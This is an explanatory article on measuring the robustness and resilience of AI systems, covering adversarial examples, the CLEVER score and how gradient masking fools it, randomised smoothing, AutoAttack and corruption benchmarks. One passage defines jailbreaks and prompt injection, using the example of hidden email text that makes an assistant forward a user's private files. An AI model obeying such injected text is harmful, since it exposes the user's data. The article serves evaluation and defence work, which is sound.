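# Measuring the robustness and resilience of AI systems

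## What do robustness and resilience mean for an AI system?

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps its specified behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change within a stated range. Resilience is its ability to limit, withstand and recover from a disturbance or failure. People who build, buy or regulate AI systems want to measure both, because good results during development do not guarantee good results in use. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a program that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting in the clinics was poor.

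"Robust" can mean several things, and an AI system can be robust in any one sense without being robust in the others. For a program in a car that labels the road signs in camera images, it might mean that the program still labels a stop sign correctly when there is snow on it. It might also mean that the share of correct labels across a whole city stays above 95% through the winter, or that a vandal with a sticker can't make the program mistake a stop sign for something else.

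### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The *target* is the thing that must stay stable. The *modifier* is the thing that changes, the *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move before the claim fails. For the sign reader, the target could be the share of stop signs it labels correctly and the modifier the amount of snow on the sign. The domain could run from a clean sign to one with 30% of its face covered, and the tolerance could be a fall of two percentage points. Once someone has made those four choices, "is it robust?" has a yes or no answer. In symbols, the target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ if and only if

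$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\; T\,|\,do(M)=m\big) \le \alpha_T$$

where $D_M$ is the domain, $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance and $d_T$ is a measure of how far the target has moved. The term $do(M)=m$ comes from the study of causality. It means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$ and leaves everything else alone. That matters in practice: if a tester's snowy photographs also happen to come from darker days, a drop in accuracy could be the fault of the darkness.

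Freiesleben and Grote count a target as robust if it would stay stable under a given change, whether or not anyone makes that change. A test on a few thousand photographs therefore samples only a small part of the cases that a claim of robustness covers, most of which are photographs that nobody has taken.

Changing the domain can change whether the same program counts as robust. A sign reader that copes with 30% snow cover may fail at 60%. A person always sets the limits of the domain. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), this is true even in random testing, because the random changes come from a range that a human defined and that only approximates real conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard, calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" in which the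 network operates. Its example is a face detector whose domain includes faces at least 40 by 40 pixels, with typically more than 70% of the face visible.

The same standard separates local from global robustness. A local property concerns one test image, for example that every rotation of a photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees still gets the label "car". A global property covers all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to write down, and engineers check them more often, but a guarantee for one photograph does not extend to other photographs.

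The tolerance depends on how serious the consequences of an error are. Freiesleben and Grote compare a model that supports clinical decisions with one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The clinical model should be allowed to drift much less.

### What the standards bodies mean by the two words

Official definitions are looser than this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls a system robust if it performs as well as usual "under a variety of circumstances", wording NIST took from an earlier ISO/IEC document. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that a technical report in the same ISO/IEC series as the neural network standard defines robustness as the ability to maintain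 performance under *any* circumstances. Taken literally, that would require a sign reader to work even when a tarpaulin covers the sign, which no sign reader could do.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that such a definition cannot guide a test until someone states the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", which roughly correspond to Freiesleben and Grote's target and modifier. In software engineering, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same list in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, which requires a robustness assessment to specify the object under test, the behaviour with its pass mark, and the condition. However, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, analysed 560 papers and concluded that the notion is "ill-defined", with different subfields using the word for different things.

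NIST also extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, and wants systems to keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings. This is a sensible design goal, but no test can fully measure it, because a tester cannot sample situations that nobody thought of. The tester can support only the narrower claim that a system is robust within a stated range of conditions.

NIST gives two definitions of resilience. Under the broad one, a resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes, or maintains its functions and degrades "safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Under the narrow one, resilience is the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), a newer standard for engineered systems in general, uses the broad sense, which it describes as capabilities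 to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. A note in the draft of that standard (ISO/IEC, 2024) adds that what people require of a system under adversity can differ from what they require under normal conditions. For example, a car whose camera has failed does not have to read signs, but it does have to slow down and hand over to the driver.

Robustness and resilience overlap because both involve withstanding disturbances. They differ most clearly once the system's behaviour has moved outside its tolerance. At that point the robustness claim has failed, and resilience depends on how bad the behaviour gets and how soon the system recovers.

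Several neighbouring words need the same treatment. The table applies each to the sign reader, broadly following NIST's usage.

| Property | What it means for the sign reader | A finding that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Its labels are correct on photographs typical of ordinary driving | It mislabels 8% of clean, well-lit signs |
| Reliability | It works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions | It runs well for six hours, then freezes |
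| Robustness | Its labels stay correct as the images change within a stated range | Accuracy falls from 98% to 60% in snow |
| Security | Outsiders cannot steal, alter or disable the software or its data | Someone copies the model from the car's computer |
| Resilience | The car limits the damage from a failure and returns to normal | The camera fails and the car carries on at full speed |

A system can have one of the properties in the table and lack another. The theft in the fourth row, for example, leaves every label as correct as it was before. A program with poor accuracy can also be stable, if its error rate is the same in sun and snow. But documents define the boundaries between these properties differently. NIST counts resilience as a part of security. ISO/IEC's neural network standard cites a quality model that places robustness under reliability, whereas NIST discusses the two side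 by side. Anyone comparing "resilience" or "reliability" scores from two sources therefore has to check what went into each.

### Weather, attackers and broken parts

Three kinds of problem can affect the sign reader. Conditions may change naturally, as when it snows, the sun is low, or the highway authority adopts a new typeface. Someone may attack the program. Or a component may fail, as when a lens cracks or a sensor stops sending data. Tocchetti and colleagues mention real examples of the first two. Tesla's driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and stickers on the ground fooled its Autopilot.

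The image alone may not show whether a disturbance is natural or deliberate. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, note that a tester can imitate snow on a traffic sign by replacing a region of the picture with white pixels. A white sticker could produce the same picture, but an attacker would look for the program's weak spots when placing it, whereas snow lands regardless of them.

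Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, built this difference into a test of an AI system that recommends actions to power grid operators. One program simulates faulty equipment. It picks a measurement at random and, one time in five, sets it to zero as if the sensor had failed; otherwise it multiplies the reading by a random factor. The fault lasts 30 minutes on average. Another program simulates an attacker. It picks the alterations that make the best action look least attractive, but changes readings by at most 10% because, according to earlier work, the grid's own error checks miss changes that small. Both programs change only the AI system's input, not the grid itself. Tjhay and colleagues score robustness by how far decisions and results shift, and resilience by how far results drop and how long they take to recover.

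### Average case and worst case

An invented example shows how much the result depends on who picks the change. Suppose the sign reader labels 1,000 clean stop signs correctly. A tester then considers placing one small sticker on each sign, in any of 100 positions, which makes 100,000 possible photographs. Suppose also that exactly one position on each sign causes an error, and that these positions are spread evenly across the 100.

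If the sticker lands at random, the program is right on 99,000 of the 100,000 photographs, so its *average-case* performance is 99%. An attacker who can choose the position will use the bad one every time, and the program will get none of the 1,000 signs right, so its *worst-case* performance is 0%. Both calculations use the same program and the same set of possible photographs.

The average also doesn't determine the worst case. If the same 1,000 errors all fell on ten signs, the program would misread those ten wherever the sticker went and always read the other 990 correctly. The average would still be 99%, but the attacker would succeed on only ten signs in 1,000, so the worst case would also be 99%. In this set-up, an average of 99% is compatible with any worst case from 0% to 99%.

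Freiesleben and Grote's definition handles this, provided that the modifier is exact. In the version with one bad position per sign, any single position used on every sign causes ten errors, so accuracy never drops below 99%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the program is therefore robust if the modifier is "one position for all signs", but it fails completely if the modifier is "a position chosen separately for each sign". Both verdicts are correct. Describing the program only as "robust to stickers" would hide the difference.

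Averages are better for measuring robustness to natural change than robustness to attack, and researchers often use them for natural change. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a well-known approach that scores image classifiers by their average performance over a set of corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Even for natural change, an average predicts errors on the road only if the test has a similar mix of conditions.

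### The model and the system around it

The part that labels the signs is a *model*, the component that developers trained on data. The *system* is everything that works together in use, which in the car also includes the camera, the software that compares successive images, a map of speed limits, the brakes and the driver. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that failures can arise from interactions between such components, so it is hard to know whether testing the model alone is enough.

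A model's test results can understate or overstate the reliability of the whole system. Suppose the model misreads 1% of images at random, and the car acts only when three images in a row agree. If the errors are independent, the model misreads all three about once in a million times, so the system is far more reliable than the model. But a sticker appears in all three images, so the errors are no longer independent and the check may not help. The system can also fail when the model works perfectly, such as when the correct label reaches the brakes too late.

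People are also part of the system. In the power grid case, the model only recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. A human dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for more information or look for another option. A bad recommendation does harm only if the dispatcher follows it, and testing the model alone cannot show how often that happens.

Chatbots and other products built on language models have the same structure. Besides the model, they may include filters that block certain requests or answers, monitoring that alerts staff to suspicious use, and tools that let the model search the web or send email. Filters can stop an answer that the model alone would have given. If the model also has a tool for making payments, a mistake in its output can result in a wrong payment.

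### The basic vocabulary of attacks

A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as giving dangerous instructions. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually someone other than the user, who hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email, and text hidden in the email might make the assistant forward the user's private files instead. The two attacks test different behaviour, so a system that holds up well against one may do badly against the other.

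Both fit the four-part account, although the domain is awkwardly broad. For a jailbreak, the target is the model's refusal of certain requests, the modifier is the user's wording, and the domain is close to everything a person can type. With images, a tester can at least limit an attack to small changes in the pixels, but a jailbreak need not resemble the original request.

Testers therefore limit the attacker instead. A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, what it knows, what it may do and what resources it has. Tocchetti and colleagues describe the usual scale for how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, it can typically only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. The sticker example also depends on a threat model, in which the attacker could not choose the sign. If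 the attacker could choose it, one misclassified photograph among the 100,000 would be enough for the attack to succeed, so the worst-case accuracy would be 0% however the errors were spread.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. Whoever builds a robustness benchmark chooses the target, the modifier and the domain for everyone who uses it. A high score on a benchmark of snowy photographs from Norway shows that a sign reader can handle those photographs, but a buyer in Arizona, where the problems are glare and dust, needs a different test.

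## Can a formula give a model one robustness score?

A single formula for robustness is most likely to work for small changes to images. A digital image is a list of numbers, so a program can calculate exactly how far apart two images are. The correct label is also clear, because a photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after every pixel changes slightly in value.

A classifier like the sign reader computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. Researchers usually measure the size of the alteration in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single colour value. The $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values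 run from 0 to 1 and someone changes 100 of them by 0.1 each, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.1 and the $\ell_2$ distance is 1.

An obvious candidate for a robustness score is the size of the smallest change that alters the label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this the minimum adversarial distortion. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, it is

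$$\Delta_{\min}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{label}(x+\delta) \neq \text{label}(x)\}$$

The average of this number over a set of test photographs would give one score for the whole model.

### Upper and lower bounds

The smallest change is hard to find. Suppose an attack program finds a change of size 0.8 that makes a classifier mislabel a stop sign. The minimum is then at most 0.8, so 0.8 is an *upper bound*. A better program might succeed at 0.3. If every known program fails below 0.3, either no smaller change works or the programs missed one. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

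A guarantee needs a *lower bound*, a size below which no change alters the label, including changes nobody has tried. Calculating the exact size of the smallest change that does would provide this bound, but it takes far too long for large networks.

### CLEVER: a score without an attack

Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), a way to estimate a lower bound without running any attack.

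Take the classifier's score for "stop" and subtract its score for a rival label, such as "yield". The result is the *margin*, and the label can flip to "yield" only once the margin has dropped to zero. Suppose the margin is 2 and cannot drop by more than 4 for each unit of distance from the original image. Then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can flip the label. The ceiling on how fast a function can change is its *Lipschitz constant*, and a *local* Lipschitz constant only has to hold in a region around one image. Repeating the division for every rival label and keeping the smallest result gives

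$$\beta_L = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the score for the current label, $f_j(x)$ is the score for rival $j$, and $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between them. Weng and colleagues prove that this is a true lower bound, as long as $L_j$ is correct and the change stays inside the region where $L_j$ holds.

$L_j$ is hard to compute because it is the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in the region. At a single point, software can compute the *gradient*, a list of how fast the margin changes as each colour value changes, and the gradient's length as a vector gives the slope there. But no program can check every point, because the region has as many dimensions as the image has colour values. That is 3,072 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories, and 150,528 for ImageNet, a test set of larger photographs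 with 1,000 categories.

CLEVER instead samples 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, computes the slope at each and keeps the steepest. It does this 500 times, which takes 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival label. The steepest slope in the region could still lie between the sampled points, so Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in samples. If the maxima settle into any stable pattern as samples grow, they can follow only three families of curves. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has an end point that the maxima never exceed. CLEVER fits this curve to the 500 maxima, takes its end point as $L_j$, and divides the margin by it. The score cannot exceed 5, the radius of the region.

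Weng and colleagues described the score as "attack-agnostic" and, to their knowledge, the first such measure that works for any neural network classifier. Computing the score involves no attack, so it should not depend on how good the attacker is. In their tests, the score was usually smaller than the changes that real attacks needed, as a lower bound should be. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, for example, a strong attack succeeded at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.113, and the average score was 0.819.

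However, the same tests show that the score is not a true lower bound, which can never be larger than a change that fools the classifier. For Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score exceeded the size of such a change for up to 25% of images. For one small CIFAR-10 network, attacks aimed at the runner-up label succeeded at an average distance of 0.262, while the average score for the same images was 0.599. Weng and colleagues also found that the reverse Weibull curve nearly always fitted their samples. But this only tests the slopes that the sampling found, so a steep region too narrow for any sample to land in would not affect the fit.

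### The staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, built a case where this goes as wrong as it can. He started with an ordinary, fragile network $N$ and put a rounding step in front of it, so that the new classifier is $f(x) = N(h(x))$ with

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}$$

The brackets mean "round up to the next whole number". For a colour value of 0.5, multiplying by 255 gives 127.5, which rounds up to 128, and dividing by 255 gives 128/255, or about 0.502. Values just below 0.5 give the same result, so the graph of $h$ is a staircase with 255 steps.

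Ordinary image files store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the staircase leaves unchanged. The new classifier therefore gives every stored image the same label as the old network did, so any stored image that fooled the old network also fools the new one.

The gradient, though, is zero almost everywhere, because each step of a staircase is flat and a tiny change in a colour value usually changes nothing. The slope is undefined only at the jumps between steps, and a random point has zero probability of landing exactly on one, so all 512,000 sampled slopes are zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant is therefore zero, dividing by it gives an infinite result, and the score reaches its cap of 5. The average $\ell_2$ scores that Weng and colleagues reported for attacks towards any wrong label were between 0.045 and 0.865, so a network with no defence would score higher than all of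 them.

One objection is that CLEVER's theorem assumes the function has a Lipschitz constant, and a function with sudden jumps has none. Goodfellow dealt with this by replacing each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The function then satisfies the assumption, and shrinking the ramps makes the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. The theorem is still correct, because the true Lipschitz constant is the enormous slope of a ramp and dividing by it would give a tiny lower bound, but the sampling fails because it misses the ramps.

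Goodfellow also argued that the theorem's conditions never strictly hold on a real computer. Digital arithmetic rounds every number to a limited number of digits, so any non-constant function changes in small jumps. This is usually harmless, but rounding can also turn a small gradient into exactly zero. CLEVER cannot detect this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method has failed.

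The general name for this problem is *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes the gradient useless, for example by making it zero, noisy or misleading, without making the classifier much harder to fool. Developers can do this by accident. Masking also defeats many attack programs, because they use the gradient to decide how to change the image, but the upper bound from a defeated attack is still true, though loose. Goodfellow pointed out that an estimate of a bound, which is what CLEVER gives, is not itself a bound, and when masking defeats CLEVER, the supposed lower bound is false.

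### The reply, and what survives

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique from research on breaking defences. The staircase hardly changes an image, so $h(x)$ is close to $x$. The evaluator can therefore run the image through the staircase as usual but ignore it when computing the gradient. This recovers the slopes of the fragile network.

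They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of masking: rounding each colour from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. With the runner-up label as the target, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither raised the score, which was the right result. They also argued that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know what every layer does and can correct for it.

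The same paper added a version of the score that also uses curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. This version gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up label, but for only 24% when the target was random.

The reply answers the staircase example, but CLEVER loses much of its appeal because someone now has to notice the masking layer and choose a good substitute for it, as a skilled attacker would. A designer can do this with their own network, but a buyer can't rely on a vendor's high score unless someone independent has inspected the model. The corrected score is also still an estimate, so it doesn't guarantee that the model is robust.

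Scores of this kind can help testers decide which models to test first. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that RDI, a newer attack-free score, runs about 30 times faster than a standard battery of attacks. Over ten CIFAR-10 models, the RDI ranking and the attack-based ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, meaning they agreed on the order of roughly 41 of the 45 possible pairs. A separate check for gradient masking caught 11 of 12 known cases, but a vendor could still game the score by using the kind of masking that the check missed.

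### Certified bounds

Some methods do prove a lower bound on robustness, called a *certified bound*. No change of a stated kind within that bound alters the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the best-known example that works on large networks.

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier out of an old one. For each image, the smoothed classifier adds random noise many times, runs the old classifier on every noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the old classifier gives the top label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

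$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If the tester knows only $p_A$, the other labels share at most $1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose the noise is 0.5 and a stop sign keeps the label "stop" in 99% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If only 90% of the copies kept the label, the radius would drop to about 0.64, and at 50% it would be zero.

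An attacker who alters the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof looks for the worst possible old classifier, meaning the one that would lose the most "stop" labels when the cloud moves, among all those that label 99% of the original cloud "stop". Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for this classifier, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share of "stop" from 99% to about 91%, and "stop" keeps its majority until the shift reaches 1.16. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

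Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so smoothing relies on random samples, as CLEVER does. Only smoothing gives a guarantee, because it estimates a proportion, and statisticians can put firm error limits on a proportion however strangely the classifier behaves. CLEVER estimates a maximum, which may lie in a region so small that every sample misses it. The staircase doesn't affect smoothing's guarantee, because the theorem assumes nothing about the old classifier and never uses its gradient. Cohen and colleagues took 100,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate.

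The certificate still leaves out most of what people mean by robustness. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it guarantees nothing about a company's product if the company ships the original. It holds for one image at a time. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too.

The certificate's biggest limit is that it covers only changes within a small $\ell_2$ distance of the input. Suppose a sticker covers a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which has 1,200 values at three colour values per pixel. If each value moves by half its range, the $\ell_2$ distance is 0.5 × √1200, or about 17, which is 15 times the radius in the example. The certificate does not cover the sticker, nor does it cover snow or a tilted camera. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with other kinds of noise,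 which can certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to choose the shape in advance.

Smoothing is also expensive. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. More noise allows larger radii but costs accuracy, as their results show:

| Noise | Correct on unaltered images | Certified radius | Correct and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
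| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The smoothed classifier also abstains when no label has a clear lead, and an attacker can force it to abstain even with a change slightly inside the certified radius. For the sign reader, failing to label a stop sign could be as bad as mislabelling it.

### Robust accuracy

Most researchers who compare image classifiers today use a simpler number, *robust accuracy*, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under *every* change up to a fixed maximum size. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

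Robust accuracy can also be bounded from above and below. An image does not count as robust if an attack fools the classifier on it, so attacks give an upper bound. Certificates give a lower bound. Occasionally the two nearly meet. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier of handwritten digits with a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, for which the paper's attacks gave an upper bound of 93.96%. The gap is much wider for most networks.

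An upper bound from attacks is loose if the attacks are weak, and before 2020 researchers usually chose and tuned their own attacks when they tested a new defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning. The standard attack uses the gradient to move the image a small step, pulls it back if it has left the permitted range, and repeats. Its success depends heavily on the step size. Their version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. They combined two forms of it with two other attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients, and called the package AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

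Using different attacks matters because masking can stop one but not another. On one CIFAR-10 model, the first attack in the package left 89.48% of images correctly labelled, while another left 0.00%. A researcher who ran only the first would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same input. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 points for eight of these. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of one from an evaluation that used much more computation. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

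RobustBench, a public leaderboard, turned AutoAttack into something close to an agreed score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the permitted sizes of change, run the evaluation themselves and list the results side by side. The software also flags its result when it looks unreliable. If anyone submits a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower score.

The best result has risen slowly. An early version of the leaderboard on the RobustBench site, from about the end of 2020, had a top score of 65.87% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 98 models in the same category, published between 2018 and 2024, and found an average of 53.44% and a best result of 75.28%. The best model is a large network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a different model as number one, possibly from an older copy of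 the leaderboard, so the order at the very top is less certain than the general level. Either way, after years of work on ten categories of tiny photographs, attackers can still fool the best listed model on about one image in five by changes that hardly alter the picture. (It also mislabels about 6% of images that nobody has altered.)

Even in this narrow setting, researchers need more than one number. The best model in Bunzel's analysis labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best model without a defence. Bunzel reports ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy separately because he considers the trade-off two-dimensional. No formula can determine which model a company should choose, since one that rarely faces attackers might reasonably prefer the undefended model.

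### The conditions behind the score

RobustBench can use a standard attack because it restricts which models can enter. A model must have gradients that are generally nonzero, must always give the same output for the same input, and must not solve an optimisation problem each time it labels an image. Croce and colleagues say that defences outside these limits need attacks designed specifically for them, which nobody has managed to standardise.

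These rules exclude some potentially good models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a model with random components, using a version of AutoAttack for such models. This is higher than the best result in Bunzel's analysis, but the two numbers come from different tests. There is also reason for caution because similar claims have shrunk when re-tested. In 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested six randomised models from three papers, testing three of the models at two different limits on the size of change. All nine results were lower than the papers had reported, seven by more than 10 points.

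Free-form text, such as a conversation with a chatbot, fails nearly every condition that makes the image score work.

| What the score needs | Small changes to images | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes leave the correct answer the same | A stop sign remains a stop sign | Adding "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it |
| A distance sets the range of changes | $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ | No distance reliably tracks meaning |
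| Gradients guide the search | Colour values can move by tiny amounts | A tiny step from one word usually lands on no word at all |
| A program can check for success | The label is right or wrong | Someone must judge whether an answer is harmful |
| The same input gives the same output | RobustBench requires it | Chatbots usually choose words partly at random |
| The tester has the whole model | RobustBench assumes it | Many companies only let outsiders send inputs and read outputs |

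The problems in the first two rows are the most serious. Better software or fuller access could help with the others, but robust accuracy makes no sense without a set of changes that don't alter the correct answer. A tester could create such a set by allowing only swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. Some of the mathematics for images would then apply, and the tester might even obtain a certificate. The certificate would cover only those swaps, though, and a person attempting a jailbreak can write an entirely new message.

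## Can robustness to different kinds of change be added up?

A buyer comparing two sign readers might have separate test results for snow, fog, glare and stickers, and would probably like one overall score for each product. The buyer could average the results, but the average would depend on which changes the tester included, how the tester scaled each result, and how much each result counts.

### Averaging over natural changes

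The best-known score for natural change comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness, and four digital effects such as JPEG compression.

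Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of photographs that a network mislabels at severity $s$. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. Its results for single corruptions range from 57 for brightness to 89 for a blur that resembles frosted glass.

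Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet. Any baseline puts the results on a common scale, but the choice can change which classifier wins. Suppose the reference network mislabels 50% of brightened photographs and 90% of noisy ones. Classifier P mislabels 20% and 80%, and classifier Q mislabels 35% and 60%. Q has the lower plain average, at 47.5% compared with P's 50%. After division by the reference, P has the lower score, at 64 compared with Q's 68. Corruptions that the reference network handled well count for more, because dividing by a small number magnifies the differences. AlexNet's strengths are not a good reason to treat brightness as more important than noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) gives the plain average next to the mCE, and notes that researchers have prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways.

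The list of corruptions also determines how much each kind counts. Three of the 15 are types of noise, so noise has 20% of the weight, while fog is a single entry and has less than 7%. Rain or mud on the lens has no weight because Hendrycks and Dietterich put it in a separate set for use during development.

### Subtracting ordinary accuracy

A classifier that does better on clean photographs usually does better on corrupted ones too, so a good mCE may only show that a network is accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean photographs before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but corruption lowers its accuracy by slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between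 the two networks. Some larger networks did better on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

Plain subtraction is a little unfair to accurate networks, though. AlexNet already mislabels 43.5% of clean photographs, so it can lose at most 56.5 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9% and can lose up to 76.1.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead compared each model with what is normal for a model of its accuracy. They took 78 ordinary classifiers and fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts accuracy on a changed test set from accuracy on the standard one. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

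$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed one. Suppose that ordinary sign-reading models with 90% accuracy in their home city get 78% in a new city, and those with 80% at home get 65%. A developer modifies one of the 90% models, and its accuracy falls to 80% at home and 75% in the new city. Its effective robustness rises from 0 to 10 points, because 75% is 10 points above the 65% expected of a model with 80% at home, but it reads fewer signs correctly in both cities. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the changed test set, which is −3 points here. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

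"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or attacks. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the process that produced the original. People label ImageNetV2 about as accurately as the original, so a robust classifier should not do much worse on it.

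Nearly every model did worse by almost exactly the amount its ordinary accuracy predicted. Most methods for improving robustness gave no effective robustness to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model got no benefit from 300 million training images.

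Synthetic tests were also poor predictors of natural robustness. Among models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). Taori and colleagues acknowledge that individual corruptions may predict better than the average across corruptions. Models trained to resist attacks also gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames. On one video test, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points but their relative robustness averaged −8.5, meaning they were steadier but less accurate.

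These results cover image classifiers from 2020 and earlier. Measuring effective robustness also requires a reliable trend to compare against, which some tasks lack.

### Do gains carry over?

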